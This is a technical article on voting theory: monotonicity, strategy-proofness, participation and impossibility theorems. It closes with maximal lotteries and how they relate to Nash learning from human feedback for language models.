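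Split Cycle is monotonic for much the same reason as the Schulze method. A rival defeats A only if its margin over A is greater than the strength of every chain from A back to that rival. Raising A cannot increase that margin or weaken those chains, so an undefeated A stays undefeated.

The rule gives up a single winner here, tying A and D even though all the margins differ. Any rule must keep both A and D if it follows the majority between two candidates, elects the candidate with the smallest defeat in a three-candidate cycle, and satisfies binary expansion consistency.

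Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, prove that choosing someone else in the three-candidate cycles does not help. Since no anonymous and neutral rule can be resolute for every electorate, they consider two weaker demands:

- Quasi-resoluteness: the rule must name one winner whenever the margins between all pairs of candidates are different.
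- Alpha-resoluteness: adding a candidate who loses head to head to a current winner must not increase the number of winners.

No anonymous and neutral rule can satisfy both binary expansion consistency and quasi-resoluteness once there are four candidates. Four is the smallest such number, because ranked pairs, the Schulze method, minimax and Split Cycle all satisfy both with up to three candidates.

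The result for alpha-resoluteness also assumes that the rule picks one winner in a two-candidate race unless the votes are equal. Under that assumption, no anonymous and neutral rule satisfies both alpha-resoluteness and binary expansion consistency in all elections with up to six candidates, though some rule does with up to five. Split Cycle violates alpha-resoluteness in the 27-ballot election, where adding B turns A's outright win into a tie with D.

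Giving up neutrality would remove the conflict, but giving up monotonicity would not, because neither theorem assumes it. Holliday and colleagues describe a rule that lists the candidates in a fixed order and elects the first one who does not lose head to head to anyone further down the list. It always elects exactly one winner and satisfies binary expansion consistency, but the winner can depend on the order. On the seventeen ballots, the rule elects B when the order is A, B, C, and it elects A when the order is C, A, B.

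Holliday and Pacuit think the ties are worth accepting. They tested how much of the other rules' decisiveness comes from rejecting candidates like A and D by generating random profiles and picking out those in which the Schulze method had fewer winners than Split Cycle. With seven candidates, more than half of these profiles contained a candidate who would have won if some newcomer had not run, beat that newcomer head to head, and still lost under the Schulze method. For ranked pairs, with six or seven candidates, the figure was about 85 percent.

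These percentages cover only the elections in which the rules differ, and random profiles produce more cycles than real voters usually do. A committee that uses Split Cycle must also break its ties. Whether it picks A or D from the 27 ballots, it rejects a candidate whom a losing newcomer should not have been able to unseat. Holliday and Pacuit suggest a random draw or another round of voting, which at least gives both candidates a chance.

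The choice between Split Cycle and its rivals therefore depends on whether a tie in a complicated cycle is acceptable. It probably is for a small committee that can discuss the tied candidates and vote again. The case for ranked pairs or the Schulze method is stronger when an election must fill an office the same night.

### How computers helped to prove the theorem

Holliday and colleagues first proved a weaker version of the four-candidate theorem by hand. This version also assumes that the result stays the same if every voter is copied an equal number of times, or if one ballot of each possible ranking is removed. The proof starts with a 96-voter election between A, B and C. For each possible winner, they show how to add a fourth candidate, D, so that binary expansion consistency requires both D and the original winner to win. The margins all differ, so quasi-resoluteness forbids this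 tie.

Without the extra assumptions, there are too many cases to check by hand. A direct computer search is also difficult, because six voters can rank five candidates in almost three trillion ways. Holliday and colleagues therefore began with rules that depend only on margins, and with elections in which the margins are all different and come from the list 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. If elections that differ only in the candidates' names count as one, this leaves 6 elections with two candidates, 160 with three and 1,920 with four.

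The program next translates the question into logic. For each candidate in each election, it creates a statement that this candidate wins, for 8,172 statements in all. It then adds 38,092 conditions, some requiring exactly one winner in each election and the rest expressing binary expansion consistency. A SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, found that these cannot.

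This result rules out only methods based on margins, and some rules, such as instant-runoff voting, use more information. A separate argument extends it to all anonymous and neutral rules. Suppose such a rule met the conditions. For any set of margins, we could construct a standard profile with margins in the same proportions and apply the rule to it, which would give us a new rule that uses only margins. Holliday and colleagues design the standard profiles so that the new rule would inherit all the required properties, but the solver result rules out any margin-based rule with those properties.

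The most obvious risk in such a proof is a mistake in translating the voting problem into logic. Holliday and colleagues checked this step with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They used a smaller set of 716 elections that still produces the contradiction, and proved in Lean that any rule of the required kind would satisfy the conditions given to the solver. The solvers ran outside Lean, but several standard ones gave the same answer. The argument that extends the result from margins to all rules is an ordinary written proof. Even 716 elections are too many for a person to work through, so the computer's part of the proof confirms that the conflict exists but gives no short explanation of why.

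## What stronger monotonicity demands of a single winner

A plurality winner can lose after some voters change their ballots, even if none of them moves it below a candidate they had ranked lower. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, two rank them BAC and two rank them CBA. A wins with three first places, against two each for B and C. If the two CBA voters switch to BCA, B wins with four first places, although A is last on those two ballots both before and after the change. Ordinary monotonicity does not cover this case, because the two voters swapped B and C without raising A.

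Maskin monotonicity requires that a winner stay a winner whenever no voter moves another candidate above it, however else the ballots change. The economist Eric Maskin came to this condition in the 1970s by asking which voting rules could describe the outcome of a game between self-interested players. If the players' moves are in equilibrium and elect A, no player can get a candidate they like better by changing only their own move. That remains true if the players' rankings change without any candidate rising above A, so the same moves are still in equilibrium and still elect A.

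The Borda count, minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all elect A on the seventeen ballots, and all of them violate Maskin monotonicity. If the six ABC voters swap B and C, A stays first on their ballots, so Maskin monotonicity requires A to keep winning. But C, which already beat A by 9 to 8, now also beats B by 11 to 6. This makes C the Condorcet winner, so minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect C. The Borda count does too, by 20 points to A's 19.

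Every resolute rule that elects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists violates this stronger monotonicity. In a three-candidate majority cycle, one rival beats the elected candidate head to head. If every voter moves the third candidate to the bottom, the elected candidate has not fallen behind anyone on any ballot, but the rival is now the Condorcet winner and must be elected.

### Why only a dictatorship qualifies

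The Muller-Satterthwaite theorem extends this problem to all resolute rules. It assumes at least three candidates, a fixed group of voters, and a rule that names exactly one winner for every possible profile of strict rankings. Any such rule that satisfies Maskin monotonicity and is unanimous, meaning it elects any candidate whom every voter ranks first, is a dictatorship. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) states the result as an equivalence, since a dictatorship also meets both conditions.

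The result depends on each of its assumptions. With two candidates and an odd number of voters, majority rule is both unanimous and Maskin monotonic. The rule that always elects A is Maskin monotonic but not unanimous. If every profile that can occur has a Condorcet winner, electing that candidate also meets both conditions, because a Condorcet winner remains one when no voter newly ranks another candidate above them.

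Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a short proof. With three candidates, it starts from a profile in which everyone votes ACB, so A wins by unanimity. The voters then move B to the top of their ballots, one voter at a time. Once every ballot is BAC, B must win. C cannot win along the way. If it did, it would also have won at the start, because undoing the changes would not lower C against anyone. The winner therefore switches from A to B when B passes A on some voter's ballot, and that person is called the pivotal voter.

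| Profile | Earlier voters | Pivotal voter | Later voters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BAC | ABC | ACB | A |
| 2 | BAC | BAC | ACB | B |
| 3 | BCA | BAC | CAB | B |
| 4 | BCA | ABC | CAB | A |
| 5 | CBA | ACB | CAB | A |
| 6 | CBA | ACB | CBA | A |

Profiles 1 and 2 are the moments just before and after the switch. The other winners follow from Maskin monotonicity:

- In profile 3, B stands no lower than in profile 2, so B still wins.
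- Profile 4 differs from profile 3 only in how the pivotal voter orders A and B, so C cannot win. If B won, B would also win profile 1, where it stands no lower. So A wins.
- In profile 5, A stands no lower than in profile 4, so A still wins.
- Profile 6 differs from profile 5 only in how the later voters order A and B, so C cannot win. If B won, it would still win after the pivotal voter moved C to the top. But then C would be first on every ballot and would have to win by unanimity. So A wins.

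A wins in profile 6, where the pivotal voter ranks A first and everyone else ranks A last. In any other profile where the pivotal voter ranks A first, no voter ranks A lower than in profile 6, so A wins there too. By the same argument, every candidate has a voter who can elect that candidate by ranking them first. This must be the same voter for every candidate, because otherwise two voters could each elect a different candidate in the same election.

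This last step depends on resoluteness. The omninomination rule returns every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first. It is unanimous and Maskin monotonic, and it treats all voters and all candidates alike. Any voter can make any candidate a winner by ranking that candidate first, and these choices don't conflict because the rule can return several winners.

### The link to strategic voting

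A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a winner they like better by misstating their preferences. Plurality is not strategy-proof, because the two CBA voters in the seven-voter example prefer B to A and can elect B instead of A by pretending to like B best.

Muller and Satterthwaite (1977), in *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness*, showed that Maskin monotonicity, also called strong positive association, is equivalent to strategy-proofness for resolute rules that accept every profile. Some economists, including Klaus and Bochet in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, use the name "Muller-Satterthwaite theorem" for this equivalence instead of the result about dictatorships.

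Strategy-proofness implies Maskin monotonicity. Suppose A wins, one voter changes their ballot without lowering A relative to any other candidate, and B then wins. If the old ballot ranked B above A, a voter with that true ranking gains by casting the new ballot. If the old ballot ranked A above B, so does the new one, and a voter whose true ranking is the new ballot gains by casting the old one. Both cases violate strategy-proofness.

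For the other direction, suppose a voter who prefers B to A gets A by voting honestly and B by casting a false ballot. If the voter instead ranks B first and A second, B stands no lower than on the false ballot, so B must win. But only B is now above A, and B was already above A on the honest ballot, so A must win too, which is impossible under a resolute rule.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem follows. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that a resolute rule is a dictatorship if it is strategy-proof, is defined for every profile over at least three candidates, and can elect each of them. Unanimity follows from these conditions, because if A wins in some profile, Maskin monotonicity requires A to keep winning after every voter moves A to the top, however they order the rest.

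Reny presents the proof alongside an almost identical proof of Arrow's theorem, which reaches a similar conclusion about rules that rank all the candidates. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) derived the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a form a computer could check, and found gaps in the published literature.

The theorem establishes that a strategic opportunity exists in some profile, but not how common such opportunities are or whether voters could recognise one. It also applies equally to every non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners, so it helps little in choosing between them.

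### Manipulation as the price of responsiveness

Sanver and Zwicker propose a weaker property that does distinguish between common rules. It concerns cases where one voter changes their ballot and the winner changes from A to B, and it compares how that voter's old and new ballots rank A and B.

| Old ballot, which elects A | New ballot, which elects B | Who could gain by lying | Two-way monotonicity | One-way monotonicity |
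|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | B above A | Nobody | Allows | Allows |
| A above B | A above B | A voter whose true ranking is the new ballot | Forbids | Allows |
| B above A | B above A | A voter whose true ranking is the old ballot | Forbids | Allows |
| B above A | A above B | A voter with either ranking | Forbids | Forbids |

Two-way monotonicity is equivalent to strategy-proofness because it rules out every case in which a voter could gain by lying. One-way monotonicity is weaker, ruling out only cases in which a voter with either of two rankings would gain by reporting the other.

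The Borda count shows why someone might accept the cases in between. In the seventeen-ballot example, the two BAC voters can make B win by switching to BCA. If they switch one at a time and ties go to A, the second switch decides the result. This is a manipulation if the second voter's true ranking is BAC. But if it is BCA, the ballot is honest and gets the voter a better result than BAC would have. Because the ballot is the same in both cases, the rule could prevent the manipulation only by also disregarding an honest voter's low ranking of A.

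Sanver and Zwicker show that whenever a voter gains by casting a false ballot under a one-way monotonic rule, anyone whose true ranking matches that ballot does strictly better by voting honestly than by casting the first voter's honest ballot. They therefore regard manipulation under these rules as a downside of responding to what voters want.

They also warn against judging rules only by how rarely voters can manipulate them. For example, the omninomination rule with ties broken in the order A, B, C elects A whenever anyone ranks A first. A voter can therefore manipulate it only when no other voter ranks A first. If seventeen voters pick rankings at random, the chance that the other sixteen all rank someone else first is (2/3)¹⁶, or about 0.15 percent. Manipulation is rarely possible, but only because A almost always wins, regardless of what most voters prefer.

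This argument justifies some manipulation, but it sets no limit on how much to accept. The Borda count is one-way monotonic even though ranking a strong rival last is an obvious tactic.

Every scoring rule with a fixed tie-breaking order is one-way monotonic. If a voter moves A from below B to above B, A's score cannot fall relative to B's, so B cannot overtake A as a result.

Instant-runoff voting fails this condition. Suppose seventeen voters cast 6 ABC, 5 CAB and 6 BCA ballots. C drops out, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If two BCA voters switch to ABC, the ballots become 8 ABC, 5 CAB and 4 BCA. Now B drops out, and C beats A by 9 to 8. If the two voters switch one at a time, one of the switches changes the winner from A to C, however ties are broken. Yet the voter who makes that switch has gone from ranking C above A to ranking A above C. With the other ballots fixed, a voter whose true ranking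 is either BCA or ABC would therefore get a better result by casting the other ballot.

The original change from BAC to ABC does not violate one-way monotonicity, because both ballots rank A above C. Neither ordinary nor one-way monotonicity implies the other. Copeland's rule satisfies the ordinary version but not the one-way version, and Sanver and Zwicker construct a two-voter rule that satisfies the one-way version but not the ordinary one.

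With four or more candidates and enough voters, every resolute rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists also fails. Sanver and Zwicker show that under any such rule, some voter can sometimes get a better result by turning their true ranking upside down. Majority rule is strategy-proof when every allowed profile has a Condorcet winner, so the failure comes from having to name a single winner in profiles without a Condorcet winner.

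Voting upside down has the same effect as staying at home while someone with exactly opposite views votes. If the rule satisfies participation, the first voter cannot gain by staying at home. The voter with opposite views cannot lose by voting, so the first voter cannot gain from that vote either. If a voter can gain by voting upside down, the rule must therefore violate participation.

### When voting is worse than staying at home

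Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that a resolute rule cannot both satisfy participation and always elect a Condorcet winner when there are at least four candidates and at least 25 voters. With three candidates, minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order does both. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, showed that with four candidates a resolute rule can do both for up to 11 voters, but not for 12 or more.

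The proof starts with ten voters, who cast 2 ABDC, 3 BDCA, 3 CABD and 2 DCAB ballots. Exchanging A with D and B with C leaves this profile unchanged, so we need only consider the cases where A or B wins.

1. Two ABCD voters join. Participation keeps the winner among their top two, so A or B wins with twelve voters.
2. Suppose A wins with these twelve. Two BDCA voters leave. They rank A last, so A must still win, since otherwise they would have done better by staying at home in the first place. An ACDB voter joins, and A must win again. But C now beats every rival by 6 to 5.
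3. Suppose instead that B wins with these twelve. A DCAB voter, who ranks B last, leaves, and B must still win. Then two CABD voters leave. They rank only D below B, so the winner is now B or D.
4. If it is B, two BADC voters join, and B must still win. But A is now the Condorcet winner.
5. If it is D, one ABCD voter leaves and three DCBA voters join, and D must still win. But B is now the Condorcet winner.

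Each case ends in a contradiction. Extra candidates do not help, because the proof still works if every voter ranks them at the bottom.

Brandt and colleagues found the proof with a SAT solver. Like Holliday and colleagues, they began with rules that use only head-to-head margins. The first proof used ten of the 24 possible rankings of four candidates. They then searched profiles built from those ten and found a proof that covers all resolute rules.

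For up to 11 voters, the solver produced a working rule in the form of a table listing a winner for each of 1,204,215 sets of margins. The rule picks a minimax winner in 99.8 percent of them. It can't always do so, because no way of breaking minimax's ties satisfies participation with four candidates and seven or more voters. For Kemeny's rule, which elects the top candidate of the ranking that agrees most with the voters' pairwise preferences, the limit is four voters. A committee of eleven can therefore have both properties, but only by looking up the winner in a table.

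### How voters judge a tie

The theorems above all assume a single winner, which a fair rule cannot always provide. If a rule may return a tied set, strategy-proofness depends on when a voter prefers one set to another. Three assumptions are common:

- Optimists compare only the best candidate in each set.
- Pessimists compare only the worst.
- Under Kelly's extension, named after Jerry Kelly, a voter prefers one set to another only if every candidate in the first is at least as good as every candidate in the second.

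The profile ABC, BCA, CAB shows how they differ. Any fair rule must return all three candidates. If the ABC voter switches to BAC, B beats both rivals by 2 to 1, so a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner now elects B alone. A pessimistic voter gains from the switch because C can no longer win, while an optimistic voter loses the chance of A. Under Kelly's extension, the voter cannot compare the two results, since B is better than C but worse than A.

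Kelly's extension, which describes voters who know nothing about how a tie will be broken, makes manipulation harder but does not rule it out. In the seven-voter plurality example, one CBA voter can turn A's victory into a tie between A and B by switching to BCA. This voter prefers B to A, so the tie is at least as good for them as A's victory, however it is broken. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and plurality with a runoff can also be manipulated in this sense.

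*Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (Brandt, 2010) shows that set-monotonicity prevents manipulation in Kelly's sense. A rule is set-monotonic if the set of winners stays the same whenever a voter lowers a losing candidate. For resolute rules, this is Maskin monotonicity, but irresolute rules can satisfy it without being dictatorial.

To see why set-monotonicity prevents manipulation, suppose a voter's honest ballot makes X the set of winners, and a false ballot makes it Y, which the voter prefers under Kelly's extension. Let m be the member of Y whom the voter likes least. Now consider a third ballot that ranks m and every candidate the voter likes better than m at the top, in the order of the false ballot, and the remaining candidates below them in their honest order. No member of X is ranked below a candidate it beat on the honest ballot, so set-monotonicity requires the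 winners to be X. No member of Y is ranked below a candidate it beat on the false ballot, so the winners must also be Y. X and Y are therefore the same set, and the voter gains nothing by lying.

Several known rules are set-monotonic:

| Rule | Who wins |
|---|---|
| Omninomination | Everyone with at least one first place |
| Pareto | Everyone except candidates whom all voters rank below the same rival |
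| Condorcet | The Condorcet winner, or everyone if there is none |
| Top cycle | The smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it |
| Minimal covering set | The smallest group in which, for each outsider, some member beats both the outsider and every member the outsider beats |
| Bipartisan set | The candidates whom two parties would nominate with positive probability in equilibrium, if each nominated one candidate and wanted to win head to head |

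On the seventeen ballots, all six rules return A, B and C, both before and after the two BAC voters raise A. A never loses by gaining support, but the rules eliminate no candidates. The six rules sometimes give different results. In the 27-ballot election where ranked pairs elected D and the Schulze method elected A, the top cycle contains all four candidates, while the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set exclude B.

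Some indecisiveness is unavoidable because set-monotonicity conflicts with positive responsiveness, which requires that raising a tied winner make it the only winner. A rule can also be strategy-proof in Kelly's sense just by returning many candidates. Voters can compare two different sets only if the sets share at most one candidate, so any rule that always returns at least seven of ten candidates qualifies.

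Brandt's result also removes the conflict with participation. If a set-valued Condorcet rule uses only head-to-head margins and is strategy-proof under Kelly's extension, voters cannot gain by abstaining either. For voters who can compare any two sets, allowing ties helps much less. The limits that Brandt and colleagues found for four candidates are:

| How voters compare sets | Condorcet rule with participation possible | Impossible |
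|---|---|---|
| As optimists | Up to 16 voters | From 17 |
| As pessimists | Up to 13 voters | From 14 |
| Rule must satisfy both | Up to 11 voters | From 12 |

Brandt's positive result depends on ballots without ties. If voters can be indifferent between candidates, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is strategy-proof under Kelly's extension with three or more candidates. For three candidates, his proof uses nine voters. For each candidate, two voters like that candidate least and are indifferent between the other two. The remaining three vote ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose B is among the winners; the other cases are symmetrical. If the two voters who like B least both claim to prefer A to C, A becomes the Condorcet winner and wins alone. If the first voter's claim alone removes B from the winners, that voter gains. Otherwise, adding the second voter's claim removes B, and the second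 voter gains.

Kelly's extension also assumes that voters do not know how ties will be broken. If a committee announces a fixed tie-breaking order in advance, the rule and the order together select a single winner, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again. Kelly's extension therefore suits a committee that will settle ties by discussion better than an election where the law specifies how to break them.

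### The Duggan-Schwartz theorem

John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz showed in 1992 that stronger comparisons by voters sharply limit which rules can prevent gains from lying. The best-known version of their theorem, due to Alan Taylor, applies to rules with at least three candidates, each of whom wins alone in some profile. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying under such a rule, it has a weak dictator, a voter whose first choice is always among the winners.

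The original version assumes that voters assign a probability to each candidate in a tied set, with a positive probability for the best and the worst, and maximise expected utility. Ianovski (2016) proves in *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem* that the two versions are equivalent. Suppose a false ballot gives an optimist a better best candidate, who then has probability δ of winning. If the voter values this candidate at 2/δ and no candidate has negative value, the expected utility from lying is at least 2. If the voter also values everyone in the honest result at 1 or less, lying raises the voter's expected utility, however small δ is. A similar argument works for pessimists. Conversely, if a voter assigns probability one half each to the best and worst candidates, a lie can raise expected utility only by improving one of them.

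The theorem does not apply to rules that always elect several people, since no candidate can then win alone. In *Manipulability of consular election rules*, Ianovski and Wilson (2016) prove that a strategy-proof rule for electing a committee of two must have a dictator unless it amounts to two separate single-winner rules that never elect the same person. They suspect that something similar holds for larger committees, but see many obstacles to proving it.

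If an anonymous rule has one weak dictator, every voter must be one, since voters can swap ballots without changing the result. Every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first is then among the winners, as under the omninomination rule. In an election with a million voters, a candidate whom one person ranks first would tie with a candidate whom everyone else ranks first. No rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can allow this, so optimists or pessimists can manipulate the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, even though all three are strategy-proof under Kelly's extension.

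## Choosing by lottery instead of naming one winner

An anonymous and neutral rule cannot elect a single candidate from the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, but it can give each candidate a one-in-three chance, because renaming the candidates leaves this lottery unchanged. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) defines anonymity and neutrality for lotteries. Anonymity means that every candidate keeps the same probability if voters swap ballots, and neutrality means that candidates who swap names also swap probabilities. For any number of voters and candidates, a rule can meet both conditions and return exactly one lottery, which is then drawn to pick one winner.

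Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, think a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial. They see more promise in decisions a group makes often, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next, because luck evens out over time. The probabilities can also serve as shares of a budget. A language model is similar because it already draws its answers from a probability distribution.

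### Two ways to set the odds

Random dictatorship picks one ballot at random and elects the candidate at the top of it. Each candidate's chance of winning is therefore its share of first places, which on the seventeen ballots is 6/17 for A, 6/17 for B and 5/17 for C. Lying cannot help a voter, because their ballot matters only if it is picked, and then they want their true favourite at the top. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more candidates, random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof lottery rule that treats voters alike and can elect each candidate with certainty.

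The weakness of random dictatorship is that it ignores everything below the first choice on a ballot, so a candidate whom every voter ranks second cannot win. It also gives a candidate whom five voters in six rank first a one-in-six chance of losing.

Maximal lotteries use the head-to-head margins instead. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name a candidate, and the player whose candidate wins head to head receives the margin from the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should name it. In a cycle, a player who always names the same candidate loses to an opponent who names the one that beats it, so players do better to vary their choice at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities with which a player never loses on average, whatever the opponent names. If p(x) is the probability of x and M(x, y) is the margin of x over y, this means

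Σₓ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every candidate y.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery exists, and there is only one if the number of voters is odd. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail.

With three candidates in a cycle, we can solve the game by hand. Suppose A beats B by a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c. There is one condition for each candidate the opponent might name:

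- Against A: c · p(C) ≥ a · p(B)
- Against B: a · p(A) ≥ b · p(C)
- Against C: b · p(B) ≥ c · p(A)

Dividing the first by ac, the second by ab and the third by bc gives p(C)/a ≥ p(B)/c, p(A)/b ≥ p(C)/a and p(B)/c ≥ p(A)/b. These inequalities run in a circle, so the three fractions must be equal:

p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = b : c : a.

Each candidate's probability of winning is proportional to the margin between the other two. On the seventeen ballots, the margin is 5 between A and B, 7 between B and C, and 1 between A and C, so A, B and C win with probabilities 7/13, 1/13 and 5/13.

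### More support, smaller chance

A lottery rule is monotonic if raising a candidate on some ballots, with nothing else changed, never lowers that candidate's probability. For a rule that always gives one candidate probability 1, this condition is the same as ordinary monotonicity. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this definition for methods that train language models in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) applies the same condition to voting and calls it "weak mono-raise monotonicity".

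Random dictatorship is monotonic because raising A on a ballot never reduces the number of ballots that rank A first. Maximal lotteries are not monotonic. In the familiar example, changing two ballots from BAC to ABC lowers A's probability of winning.

| Rule | Candidate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | A | 6/17 (35%) | 8/17 (47%) |
| | B | 6/17 (35%) | 4/17 (24%) |
| | C | 5/17 (29%) | 5/17 (29%) |
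| Maximal lottery | A | 7/13 (54%) | 7/17 (41%) |
| | B | 1/13 (8%) | 1/17 (6%) |
| | C | 5/13 (38%) | 9/17 (53%) |

Under the maximal lottery, the first voter's change lowers A's chance of winning from 54 to 47 percent, and the second voter's change lowers it to 41 percent.

The change raises A's margin over B from 5 to 9. If the opponent in the game names A, a player who names B now loses 9 instead of 5, and only C, which beats A by 1, can offset that loss. The lottery must therefore give C nine times the probability of B, up from five times. The ratio of A's probability to B's stays at 7 to 1, because it depends only on their margins against C. So C's probability rises and the other two fall, although no voter has moved C.

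As long as the cycle lasts, A's probability is b/(a + b + c). A voter who raises A past B adds 2 to a, which makes A less likely to win. A voter who raises A past C subtracts 2 from c, which makes A more likely to win. Moving A from last place to first does both, so A's probability stays the same unless the cycle ends. On the seventeen ballots, a single BCA voter can end the cycle by switching to BAC, because A then beats C by 9 to 8 and wins with certainty. A campaign for A should therefore look for voters who prefer C to A. It should not try to persuade the two BAC voters to rank A first, since that would make A less likely to win.

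The failure also gives voters a reason to lie. After the change, eight voters have the ballot ABC. If one of them votes BAC instead, A's probability rises from 7/17 to 7/15, and C's falls from 9/17 to 7/15. The voter's favourite is now more likely to win and their least favourite less likely, so the lie benefits them however much or little they care about B.

Fishburn noted in 1984 that maximal lotteries can violate monotonicity, and Kim and colleagues mark them as failing it in a comparison of lottery rules. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defines monotonicity only as requiring that an elected candidate "keeps being elected" after gaining support. Maximal lotteries meet this definition if "elected" means having some chance of winning. Brandl and colleagues point out that Jean-François Laslier used monotonicity as one of the conditions to characterise the set of candidates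 with positive probability. In the example, all three candidates stay in that set. This weaker definition might be enough for a single draw. But a language model that answers the same question thousands of times will give answer A noticeably less often after A gains support, so the stricter definition, under which a candidate's probability of winning must not fall, is more relevant there.

Some versions of the rule count every head-to-head victory equally, whatever its margin. Each of the three candidates then has probability 1/3 before and after the change, because the direction of the cycle stays the same. This prevents the failure with three candidates, but these versions can still violate monotonicity when there are more.

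### What maximal lotteries offer in return

A Condorcet winner always has probability 1 in a maximal lottery, and gaining support cannot change that. With an odd number of voters, the failure can therefore occur only when there is a cycle. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters, where 98 percent of profiles had a Condorcet winner with three candidates but only 59 percent did with fifty. Cycles therefore matter little in most political elections but more when there are many options. Even then, the lottery is usually between a few candidates. With up to 30 candidates and under several assumptions about voters, an average of fewer than four had a positive probability.

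Maximal lotteries also satisfy a form of participation, which Hervé Moulin's theorem rules out for resolute rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) proves the result for maximal lotteries in a few lines. Suppose the rule returns the lottery p if everyone votes and q if a certain group stays home.

1. Among all voters, p has an expected margin of at least zero over q, because p is maximal for them.
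2. Among the voters outside the group, q has an expected margin of at least zero over p, because q is maximal for them.
3. Margins add up across voters. If p does at least as well as q among everyone, and no better than q among those outside the group, then p must do at least as well as q within the group.

For a single voter, this means that if we draw one candidate from each lottery, the voter is at least as likely to prefer the one from p as the one from q. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong call this "pairwise comparison". It doesn't depend on how strongly a voter feels. If the two BAC voters abstain, the probabilities of A, B and C are 5/15, 3/15 and 7/15, and if they vote, they are 7/13, 1/13 and 5/13. If we compare a draw from each lottery, voting gives the better result with probability 61/195 and the worse result with the same probability. But B, their favourite, has a 20 percent chance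 if they abstain and an 8 percent chance if they vote. A voter who cares mainly about B would do better to abstain, while one who mainly wants to stop C would do better to vote.

Comparing candidates in pairs does not stop voters from gaining by lying either. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong prove that, with four or more candidates, no lottery rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is strategy-proof in this sense. For three candidates, they construct a rule that meets both conditions. The ABC voter can therefore gain by lying because of a defect in maximal lotteries, not because of the Condorcet requirement alone.

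The strongest theoretical argument for maximal lotteries concerns two kinds of consistency:

- Population-consistency: if two separate electorates would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together.
- Composition-consistency: replacing a candidate with several clones leaves the other candidates' probabilities unchanged, and the clones divide the original candidate's probability as they would in an election of their own.

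For example, suppose B has probability 1/2 when running against A, and the rule would give B and a clone B′ probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 if they ran alone. When all three run, B must then have probability 1/3 and B′ must have 1/6.

Of the two conditions, the Borda count satisfies only the first, and several Condorcet rules satisfy only the second. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that no rule that returns sets of tied winners can satisfy both, assuming ties are exceptional. Among lottery rules, only maximal lotteries satisfy both, given a few basic requirements such as continuity.

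No rule satisfies lottery monotonicity as well as these two conditions, because the only rule that meets both conditions violates it. A monotonic rule must therefore violate one of the two kinds of consistency. Random dictatorship, for example, satisfies population-consistency but not the other condition. Clones of one candidate do not affect the other candidates' chances, but they might not divide their own probability in the required way.

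*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to the usual setting of voting theory, counting individual voters instead of the fraction of voters behind each ranking, as the original proof did. The new version also needs only a weaker continuity condition and allows irrational probabilities. It still assumes an unlimited supply of possible candidates, which real elections do not have, and the conflict with monotonicity depends on the same assumption. For any finite supply of five or more candidates, another rule satisfies the same conditions but returns extra lotteries for some profiles, although these are close to maximal.

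### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 as an alternative to training on a reward model, whose scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies that answer the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. The aim is an equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

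This is the voting game with every payoff divided by twice the number of voters. If eleven of seventeen people prefer A to B, the margin is 5, and the probability that a random one of them prefers A is 11/17, which exceeds one half by 5/34. Dividing every payoff by the same number does not change the best strategy, so the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery.

Nash learning therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses. If one answer beats all others, the policy always gives it, and if there is a cycle, the policy mixes answers. But suppose the seventeen ballots describe the people who compare answers. If two of them come to like A better, the equilibrium policy gives A less often, 41 percent of the time instead of 54. Cycles are also more likely than in an election with three candidates, because a prompt can have many possible answers.

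In practice, developers keep the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, or base policy. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives the equilibrium with this penalty as the policy p that satisfies

p(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Here q is the base policy, R(y) is the probability that people prefer y to an answer drawn from p, and β is the strength of the penalty. As β approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery. We can see how much β matters by solving the equation for the seventeen ballots, with a base policy that gives each answer with probability 1/3.

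| β | Probability of A before | Probability of A after |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 54% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 45% |
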